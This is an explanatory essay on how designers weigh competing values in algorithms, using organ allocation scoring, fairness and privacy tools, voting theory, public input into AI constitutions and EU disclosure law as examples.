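The fairness measure uses MELD, a score from 6 to 40 that rises with a patient's risk of dying within three months. Suppose the typical patient has a MELD of 25 at transplant in one area and 35 in another. The difference disappears if both areas make patients wait until they reach 35, which is levelling down again. A designer will notice this problem when reading the column beside the number of deaths, but may miss it when reading the column alone. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* points out that the measure also leaves a gap because patients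 can register in several places, which favours those with the resources to relocate.

### Looking for a way out

Designers should check whether some option improves both values before deciding how much of one to give up. Bertsimas and several of the same colleagues had already found a promising option by replacing MELD with a machine learning score that predicted deaths better. In simulations that kept the existing districts, ranking patients by the new score prevented an average of 418 deaths a year.

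Sharing livers more widely can also increase the total benefit, because one region may have a liver but no urgent patient who can use it, while another has the patient but no liver. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (2026) shows mathematically that combining regions creates this gain, but that the policy with the best total often leaves some region worse off than before. Suppose separate lists save 100 people in the north and 60 in the south, and the best shared list saves 90 and 85. The north would save 10 fewer people and could reasonably refuse to join. If a third policy saves 100 and 72, neither region is worse off than before. Choosing it would save three fewer people than the best shared list, but 12 more than separate lists. The paper gives a method for finding such policies, which may require a lottery that places otherwise similar patients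 in higher or lower tiers when they register.

Programs can also search for ways to ease a trade-off, and they search better when each competing objective is measured separately. In *ConflictGuide*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) had an AI coding agent repeatedly edit the code of machine learning models, including one that compresses images, where small files compete with fine detail. The agent first received a single score for each edit, as is normal. When its gains began to shrink, the researchers continued from the same point with and without separate measures of the two competing behaviours. With the separate measures, the share of proposed edits that improved both behaviours rose from 7.2% to 13.1%, and the share that worsened both fell from 29.0% to 20.7%.

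In an exploratory test on one model, an agent that saw the competing behaviours from the start concentrated on one kind of repair, while an agent that saw only the single score tried a wider mix. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend letting the agent explore first and showing it the conflict later.

The reported errors were up to 28% lower on the main task and up to 14% lower on measures of the conflict, but these are best cases. On a model of fluid flow, the main error was about 10% lower in one search and less than 1% lower in the other two. Even with the extra measures, about 87% of the proposed edits failed to improve both behaviours. The conflicts were also technical, and the experiment does not show how a committee of people would respond to the same information.

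### Drawing the frontier

When no option improves everything, the next step is to find out what the remaining options cost. Bertsimas and colleagues compared seven ways of taking distance into account. One grouped the country's 58 donation areas into larger districts, and several drew circles around the donor's hospital and gave patients in the inner circles some priority. Another ranked all but the most urgent patients by one formula:

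Score = MELD − λ × distance

Here λ (lambda) is the number of points a patient loses for each nautical mile between the two hospitals. At λ = 0, distance does not count. Suppose one patient has a MELD of 35 and is 600 miles away, and another has a MELD of 30 and is 50 miles away. At λ = 0.005 they score 32 and 29.75, so the sicker patient gets the offer. At λ = 0.01 they score 29 and 29.5, so the nearer patient gets it. At this second setting, one MELD point is worth 100 miles.

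The formula determines who gets one liver, but policymakers also need to know how many people would die in a year under it. The researchers replayed the waiting lists and donations of 2010 and 2011 under each policy, usually averaging 20 runs. Wang recounts that they did this for hundreds of policies, plotted the results and identified the policies that others beat on every measure. They left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

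The United States began using a version of the circles for livers in February 2020. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the country's allocation rules, was developing a continuous score to replace them. In July 2025 HRSA, the federal health agency that oversees OPTN, told it to pause that work, according to OPTN committee minutes (2025). Policymakers have gone further with lungs, where they chose a point on a frontier and then observed the results.

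### Choosing a point

Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, in *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, describe how a team that included some of the liver researchers worked with OPTN's lung committee. The committee had to weight the six components that add up to the new lung score. The team simulated 10,000 random sets of weights, 20 times each, and trained a fast model to predict 47 outcomes from the weights. The committee could then work back from outcomes to weights. For example, it could specify how far lungs might travel and learn which weights would lead to the fewest deaths.

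Lowering the weight on distance from 40% to 10% reduced deaths on the waiting list. Below 10%, lungs travelled much farther but few additional patients survived. The committee adopted 10%, which is the kind of "knee" that Champion recommends looking for.

A second analysis reduced the conflict between children's and other patients' access to transplants. Staff had informally estimated that children would need a weight of 30% to come ahead of adults every time. The team calculated the worst result for children at each weight and found that their transplant rate levelled off once the weight reached 15% to 20%. The committee chose 20%, which left 10 percentage points for other patients without reducing children's access.

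The committee published its proposed weights for public comment in August 2021, the OPTN Board approved them that December, and the policy took effect on 9 March 2023. OPTN also scheduled monitoring reports for the following years. Anyone could therefore find out who had chosen the weights, why, and when somebody would check the results.

### Comparing the forecast with the result

HRSA's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent One Year After Continuous Distribution* reports that, in the first year, the transplant rate rose by 16% and the rate at which patients died or became too sick for a transplant fell by 29%. Simulations had predicted that waiting-list deaths would fall by about 20% in one study and 40% in another. This before-and-after comparison cannot establish how much of the improvement came from the new weights.

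The forecast was badly wrong for patients with blood type O. The simulation had predicted that they would receive more transplants, but the report on the first three months showed a 10% fall, from 308 to 276. Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025) explain in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* that the simulation had let these patients receive lungs from donors of every blood type, when they need lungs from type O donors. In September 2023 OPTN raised the points for type O from 0.455 to 5 out of 100, and the transplant rate for these patients then increased by an estimated 29%.

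Lyden and colleagues also estimated the effect of applying the corrected points from the start. Total deaths on the waiting list in the first six months or so would have stayed at about 105, with 4.6 fewer among patients with type O and 4.1 more among patients with type A. Someone who counted only total deaths would have seen no reason to make the correction.

The team's simulation also forecast distance poorly. With a 10% weight, it gave a median of about 175 nautical miles. The actual median rose from 193 miles before the new policy to 379 after it, and to 417 after the blood type correction, according to HRSA's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type Rating*. The simulation used patients from 2009 to 2011 and, as Papalexopoulos and colleagues warned, assumed that doctors would accept and refuse organs as they had under the old rules. A separate simulation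 with newer patients predicted longer distances and also found diminishing returns at a weight of 10%. The team's trade-off curve may therefore have bent at the right weight, even though its distances were too short.

In November 2025 the OPTN Board voted to raise the weight on distance to 15% and shrink the others in proportion. HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* gives the aims as shorter distances, simpler logistics and better compliance with the rules. A proportional cut implies roughly these weights:

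| Component | 2023 policy | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying without a transplant | 25% | 23.6% |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 25% | 23.6% |
| Being a child | 20% | 18.9% |
| Being hard to match | 15% | 14.2% |
| Distance | 10% | 15% |
| Having donated an organ | 5% | 4.7% |

Distance used to count for 40% as much as the risk of dying and now counts for 64% as much. The Board also changed how distance converts into points, so the comparison is approximate.

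The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patients' group, objected that the Board had overridden the unanimous view of its own lung committee. It cited modelling that predicted more deaths among waiting patients, particularly those hardest to match. The trade magazine RT reports a study estimating that the change may displace nearly 24% of the highest-priority candidates. The Foundation says the new weights took effect in May 2026.

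The committee's original plots showed deaths against distance, cost and flights, but part of the dispute is about an objective they left out. The Board was worried about staff offering organs to patients out of order, and the Foundation replies that for lungs this problem has largely resolved itself. People who accept every point on the plots can therefore still disagree about whether the Board was right. Patients could at least see exactly what had changed, because the weights were published.

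### Asking people for weights

The lung committee chose among predicted outcomes. With other tools, people set the weights directly or give a description that a program turns into numbers.

For the liver redesign, OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines* describes an exercise in which participants compare two attributes and rate how important one is relative to the other. These ratings mean little without units. Suppose a participant says that urgency matters three times as much as distance, so the designer gives them weights of 75% and 25%. If the distance scale runs from 0 to 1,000 miles, one MELD point is worth about 88 miles. If it runs from 0 to 2,000, one MELD point is worth about 176 miles. The trade-off the participant has agreed to therefore depends on a scale that someone else chose.

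*FAIRPLAI* (Sanchez, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) lets people set fairness and privacy levels in words. It first trains many models with different privacy budgets and fairness limits. A user might then ask for "strict" fairness and "moderate" privacy. The program converts these words into numbers, discards the models that fail the limits, and looks for the most accurate of the rest. It then describes the candidates in plain language, for example as models whose approval rates will differ by no more than five percentage points. The final record includes the settings, the models that met them, the one selected and the reasons.

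The drawback of this convenience is that whoever wrote the dictionary has made part of the decision. "Moderate" privacy allows an epsilon of up to 3. By the calculation used earlier for Alice, an observer who started at 50% could then become up to 95% sure that her record was in the data. FAIRPLAI describes an epsilon of 1 as meaning that an observer "cannot confidently tell" whether a person is included, although the observer's certainty could reach 73%. It would be better to give the percentage, because some users would consider 73% fairly confident.

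Sanchez and colleagues tested FAIRPLAI on standard datasets, where it produced smaller differences between groups than automated methods did. The tests did not show whether users understand their choices. Users did test the feed sliders described earlier, but they often could not recognise their own feed after adjusting several values. The lung project has the best evidence of practical use, because a committee adopted weights that the project's analysis identified. But the committee had months of expert help, which a person adjusting a feed does not have.

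### What a careful process can still hide

A frontier contains only the options that someone thought to include. None of the seven liver schemes used a lottery, so a plot of them could not show what a lottery might achieve. In the lung analysis of distance, every point on the curve gave equal weight to the risk of dying without a transplant and expected survival after one, as the committee had asked. The committee later considered giving the risk of dying twice as much weight as survival. The curve also left out any policy of giving lungs mainly to the patients who would live longest.

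The knee also looks more objective than it is. On a smooth curve, the apparent bend moves when someone stretches one of the axes. The lung team therefore checked that the bend appeared at about the same weight for distance, cost and flights. Choosing that point still implied that the few extra lives that could be saved beyond it were not worth the extra travel, which is a value judgement that a plot cannot establish.

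An organisation that has already made up its mind could exploit all this by selecting measures that favour its preferred design, comparing that design only with bad alternatives, and writing down its reasons afterwards. The resulting document would look much like an honest one. Publishing a dated list of measures and options before anyone has seen the results makes this harder. It also helps to record the best rejected option and what finding would reopen the decision. The report on blood type O worked this way, comparing a recorded prediction with what had happened.

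### Putting a price on a life

Openness has a different kind of drawback if people resent the trade-off itself. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) examines reactions to trading "sacred" values, which a community treats as too important to compare with ordinary goods. In the first experiment, students from political groups judged deals such as buying a house or buying a human organ. On a scale from 1 to 7, their outrage averaged 4.48 for deals in things that Americans may not legally sell and 2.68 for ordinary purchases. Libertarians were the exception and hardly minded the prohibited deals.

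The second experiment happened to involve livers. The 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital manager. In one version he could pay for a liver transplant for a five-year-old, Johnny, or spend the $1 million on equipment and salaries. Tetlock and colleagues call this a taboo trade-off, because it sets a sacred value against money. In the other version he had one liver and could save either Johnny or another boy, which they call a tragic trade-off. Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, others that he found it hard and thought about it for a long time. These are the average levels of outrage:

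| | Quick, easy decision | Slow, difficult decision |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny's life or money | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Johnny's life or another boy's | 4.37 | 3.18 |

People thought better of Robert for deliberating when he had to choose between two lives, but worse of him when the choice was between a life and money. In the second case, even if he chose Johnny, outrage was about 3.4 when he had deliberated, compared with 1.5 when he hadn't. Outrage was highest, at 5.7, when he thought for a long time and then chose the hospital.

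These results give an organisation a motive to conceal its deliberations. A company that publishes how much privacy it traded for revenue may attract more anger than a competitor that made the same trade without noticing. But the results do not show that concealment is better for anyone else. Participants judged one manager and one named child, and they might react differently to a public committee choosing a rule for thousands of patients. The experiment also measured only how people felt about Robert and did not test whether quick decisions save more children.

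The contrast between the two versions suggests that designers can present some trade-offs honestly by describing them as choices between patients. Part of the harm of distance falls on other patients, because a long journey can damage an organ, even though a plot of deaths against miles looks like a trade-off between lives and money. The blood type correction also affected patients differently, reducing deaths in one group and increasing them in another. According to Tetlock and colleagues' evidence, describing such trade-offs as choices between patients also makes careful deliberation easier to accept.

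The same technique can mislead. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. A company could present a plan to sell patients' records as a choice between privacy and medical research when most of the proceeds would go to shareholders. Readers can catch this only if the published figures include the shareholders' proceeds.

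Designers may also learn something about the value from people's resentment. Hanselmann and Tanner, in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, propose that sacred values can make decisions easier because people refuse to trade them. A slider or a pairwise comparison would force someone who holds such a value to give a number that misrepresents their view. A tool could instead let them answer "do not trade this", and the designer could treat the answer as a proposed constraint. Someone would still have to tell them what other people would lose under the constraint, and they may resent hearing it.

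## Who should choose the weights when people disagree?

A designer who asks a hundred people for a weight may get a hundred different answers. This disagreement is a different problem from the hard choices discussed earlier, in which one person torn between privacy and openness may have no exact weight to report. Even if all hundred people knew their exact weights, the company would still have only one product to release. Stray, Halevy and colleagues note in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that recommender systems involve trade-offs between groups of people as well as between values.

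### A majority that goes round in circles

Suppose three people are choosing a design for a social network. The options are Private and Open, from the earlier example, and Equal, which gives every author's posts the same reach.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irene | Private | Open | Equal |
| Jamal | Open | Equal | Private |
| Kim | Equal | Private | Open |

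Each of them has a consistent ranking. But Irene and Kim prefer Private to Open, Irene and Jamal prefer Open to Equal, and Jamal and Kim prefer Equal to Private. Whichever design the company picks, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Sen's cycle came from a conflict between liberty and unanimity, but this one arises from majority voting alone.

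When majority preferences form a cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result, even if everyone votes honestly. If the company puts Private against Open and then the winner against Equal, Equal wins. If it starts with Open against Equal, Private wins, and if it starts with Equal against Private, Open wins.

The problem is milder when there are only two values, because people then have only one weight to choose. Suppose their favourite weights for privacy are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and each person likes a weight less the further it is from their favourite. The economist Duncan Black showed that the middle one, 0.4, then beats every other weight in a majority vote. The middle weight is also harder to shift by exaggerating than the average is. If the third person claims to want 1.0, the average rises from 0.4 to 0.53, but the middle weight stays at 0.4. Morreau (2025) points out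 in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no arrangement of the options along a line fits all three rankings in a cycle like the one above. With three values there are two separate weights to set, so people's favourites need not lie on a line, and cycles can return.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other voting rules have related defects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), he looked for a rule that would turn people's rankings into one social ranking and meet these conditions:

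- The rule works whatever rankings people have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, the social ranking agrees.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- The social ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

No rule meets all five conditions if there are at least three options and at least two people. Majority voting fails the second. Practical methods often fail the fifth. One example is the Borda count, which, with three options, gives each person's first choice 2 points, their second choice 1 and their last choice 0.

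*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people choose a colour. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. If a colour gets one point each time someone ranks it above another colour, red wins with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2. The paper calls this result counterintuitive because three of the five put blue first. Removing green, which nobody put first, changes the winner, and blue beats red by 3 points to 2.

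Reward models for language models are usually trained on many people's comparisons of answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in 2024 that this standard method ranks answers as a Borda count would. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) reports that the resulting rankings often go against what a majority prefers, but it also cites work showing that training can respect majorities under a practical assumption about how people label the answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every method of learning from preferences contains a voting rule, so a company that uses one has chosen a voting rule even if it regards the training as fitting a model to data.

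Another way around Arrow's theorem is to ask for ratings instead of rankings. If Irene rates Private at 90 and Open at 85, a designer can see that she hardly minds which she gets. But adding her ratings to other people's treats a point from Irene as worth the same as a point from Jamal, a comparison Arrow thought made no sense, and it rewards people who exaggerate. Collective choice is still possible under Arrow's theorem, but somebody has to decide which condition to give up.

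### Leaving the decision to the company

The company knows its system best, can correct a bad weight quickly and answers for the results. It can also publish its principles for outsiders to criticise, as Anthropic did in January 2026 with a 79-page constitution, described in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. But the Institute for Law & AI finds that only Anthropic and OpenAI publish separate documents of this kind that they use in training.

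Publication doesn't change who decides. An article in Lawfare objects that developers design their most advanced systems according to the views of a handful of employees, through opaque internal processes. A company that chooses the weights also has its own interests. *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms*, by Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, describes how Facebook asked users which posts they considered "bad for the world" and tried giving those posts less prominence. It cancelled the change because people used Facebook less, so the weight given to users' judgments depended on the company's own measure of success.

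### Asking the people affected

Users can set their own weights when each person can have a different version of the product, as with the feed sliders. This avoids a vote, but it does not work for decisions that everyone has to share or that mainly affect someone else.

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, matches surplus food from shops and other donors with organisations such as food pantries, and volunteers deliver it. Sending each donation to the nearest organisation saves the volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so poorer areas may get less. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year-long project that helped staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors settle this trade-off.

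Participants each compared 40 to 50 random pairs of organisations that differed in travel time, local poverty, the date of their last donation and other factors. A program used the answers to model each person's weights. Participants could also write their own scoring rule and then pick whichever of the two represented them better. One man chose his written rule over the learned model, although the rule predicted his choices with 76% accuracy and the model with 90%, because he trusted his principles more than his answers to individual cases. For each donation, the 23 models rank the eligible organisations, a Borda count combines the rankings, and a human dispatcher chooses from the top twelve.

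The groups did not have equal votes. When asked to divide the voting power, participants on average gave 46% to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. With three staff members and six donors, one staff member's vote counted about eight times as much as one donor's. Setting weights for the values had therefore also required deciding how much each person's vote should count. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, think that people should decide this democratically too, perhaps through a council with expert advice, but someone must then choose the council.

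*WeBuildAI* reports a simulation of the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. The Gini index, which measures inequality from 0 to 100, was 68 for the dispatchers' decisions and 42 for the algorithm's. The median trip also fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5, so the dispatchers' decisions had not been on the Pareto frontier. The simulation does not show that participation caused the improvement, because engineers who chose the weights by themselves might also have done better than busy dispatchers.

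The people who eat the food had no vote. The charity did not have their contact details, and the researchers thought these people knew too little about how the charity operated, so staff at the recipient organisations represented them. This is a serious gap in a method whose main justification is that affected people take part.

Later projects have developed parts of the idea. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), citizens help set the parameters of a program that divides a public budget, and each voter gets a receipt showing how the program spent their share. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that models contributed by different people could vote as the Pittsburgh models did, but its researchers assembled and ran their own systems centrally.

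### Asking a sample of the public

When a system affects millions of people, a representative panel is more practical than a model of everyone. Its members also have no profits to protect. The main drawback is that whoever organises the panel chooses its questions and usually decides what to do with the answers.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked 1,002 American adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography, except that the researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation.

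To select principles, software sorted the participants into two groups, each made up of people with similar opinions. It then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. The cut-off was about 0.72, the score if 85% of each group agreed. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other, and 90% of it supports a statement that only 50% of the smaller group supports. About 77% of all participants agree, but the statement scores 0.45 and fails.

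*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The multiplication partly addresses this objection, since a large majority cannot simply outvote the other group. But it protects a minority only if the software recognises it as a group. A small religious community spread across both groups would have no special protection.

The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public's constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's and put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. The model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about equally well in language and mathematics. However, participants voted on each principle separately, so they did not choose how much weight each should carry against the others. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that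 this left trade-offs between conflicting principles to the model.

OpenAI later ran an international exercise, reported in *Collective alignment* (2025), in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to at least five requests. They agreed about 80% of the time with a model that ranked the same answers by the Model Spec. Most disagreements were about the limits of expression, such as those on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI then reviewed proposed changes to the Model Spec internally and adopted some. It did not check the final proposals with the participants, who had again judged answers without weighing one principle against another.

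Some of the agreement in high-agreement results can also come from people using the same words to mean different things. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that people who all ask for truthfulness have different ideas of what makes something true. Using a language model to summarise their comments could hide such differences. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues, which found that these summaries under-represent minority views.

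Both exercises were closer to consultation than to a transfer of power. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that major developers have explored democratic methods but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted them, and *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people tire of repeated consultations that change nothing. A proposal in Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* would give real authority to a panel of randomly selected citizens, who would choose a small set of constitutions. A developer would have to adopt one of them to get federal contracts.

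### Legislatures and regulators

Elected legislatures have the strongest claim to decide for people who disagree, and voters can remove their members. They can also bind every company, so a company that protects privacy does not lose customers to one that doesn't. But legislatures work slowly and in general terms, so they could not set the threshold for every moderation program.

The European Union recently decided one of the conflicts described earlier, between privacy and testing for fairness. Its AI Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act, extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain biases, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The legislature thus accepted some loss of privacy for the sake of fairness. The amendments took effect only in July 2026, so it is too early to tell how much bias companies will find. The law also uses a constraint. *Digital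 omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that from 2 December 2026 the law prohibits AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, whatever benefits the systems may have.

Regulators and other public bodies have more expertise than legislatures and can adjust a rule more easily, but they can also impose one abruptly, as the Commerce Department did with its 2026 order on census noise. A well-intentioned system can also fail to win acceptance from the people it affects. Lee and colleagues recount that Boston tried to reduce racial disparities with a program that scheduled school start times. The designers overlooked other things that mattered to families, who objected, and the city never adopted the program.

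### What European law requires companies to reveal

Whoever sets the weights, outsiders need to know something about them in order to object. European law has four main duties that bear on this:

| Duty | Who has it | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender parameters, Digital Services Act | Online platforms, except small firms | State the main parameters, the reasons for their relative importance, and any ways to change them | In force since February 2024 |
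| Systemic risk assessment, Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess risks every year, including risks to privacy, expression and equal treatment, then reduce them and publish a report | In force since 2023 for the first companies |
| Data protection impact assessment, GDPR | Organisations planning a high-risk use of personal data | Assess necessity, proportionality and risks before starting | In force since May 2018 |
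| Fundamental rights impact assessment, AI Act | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms using AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance | Identify who could be harmed and how, and plan human oversight, before first using a high-risk system | Postponed to December 2027 |

The last duty was due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that the AI Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the delay covers most of the obligations in Chapter III, where the Act sets out this assessment. It is too early to know whether organisations will comply.

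None of the four duties requires a company to publish a numerical weight. The first comes closest, but a user who reads "we show you posts that you are likely to find interesting" learns little about how much privacy or variety the company gave up to show more interesting posts. The public learns even less from data protection assessments, because the GDPR does not require organisations to publish them. It does require organisations to seek the views of the people affected, but only "where appropriate".

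Evidence of compliance is mixed. The largest platforms published their first risk reports in late 2024. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users choose a feed not based on profiling and to stop switching them back to the default. That December the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data, which outsiders need to check a platform's account of its own risks. Under the GDPR, the Swedish regulator fined a local authority in 2019 after a school used face recognition to record attendance without an adequate assessment. These cases show that authorities enforce the duties at least sometimes, but not how many companies have changed a weight because of an assessment.

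### Can a fair procedure make a weight right?

Some philosophers would say that a company has done as much as anyone can ask if it consults everyone affected, gives them equal votes and publishes the result. Huang and colleagues cite Iason Gabriel's view that designers should look for principles widely held to be fair, through a process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage, rather than for the one true moral theory. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* similarly argues that all relevant stakeholders should negotiate the standards for each kind of AI system, and opposes simply adding up their preferences.

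The opposing view is that some weights are wrong no matter who chose them. If voters in a fair election decided that wrongly removing a post in a minority's dialect should count one sixth as much as wrongly removing any other post, the people who write in that dialect would still have a valid complaint, even though they had been allowed to vote.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls distinguishes fair bets from criminal trials. If people freely make a series of fair bets, the final distribution of money is fair whatever it is, because there is no independent standard for who should have won. But if a properly conducted trial convicts an innocent person, the result is still unjust. If Private and Open are on a par, choosing between them is like the bets, and a fair vote is a good reason to accept either. The vote about dialects is like the trial, because its result can be unjust even if the vote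 is fair.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raises a difficulty for this answer in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). People disagree about rights as much as they disagree about policy, so someone has to decide which outcomes to rule out, and Waldron would leave that decision to a majority too. This is a strong argument against a long list of forbidden outcomes drawn up by a company or a court, but a weaker one against a short list. Voting is a fair way to settle disagreements largely because it treats people as equals. A vote to discount one group's speech undermines that justification and makes it harder for the group to campaign for a reversal.

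Most disputes about weights are less clear-cut. The principle of equality doesn't determine how many extra miles a donated lung should travel to save one more patient. A fair procedure helps most in cases like this, though it may not persuade everyone. After seeing the other participants' models, one volunteer in Pittsburgh was troubled by how little weight the charity's staff gave to poverty, income and access to food. She called the algorithm fair because people had built it together, but she trusted the charity less. Someone in her position can accept the result for now and reasonably ask the group to set a date for another vote.
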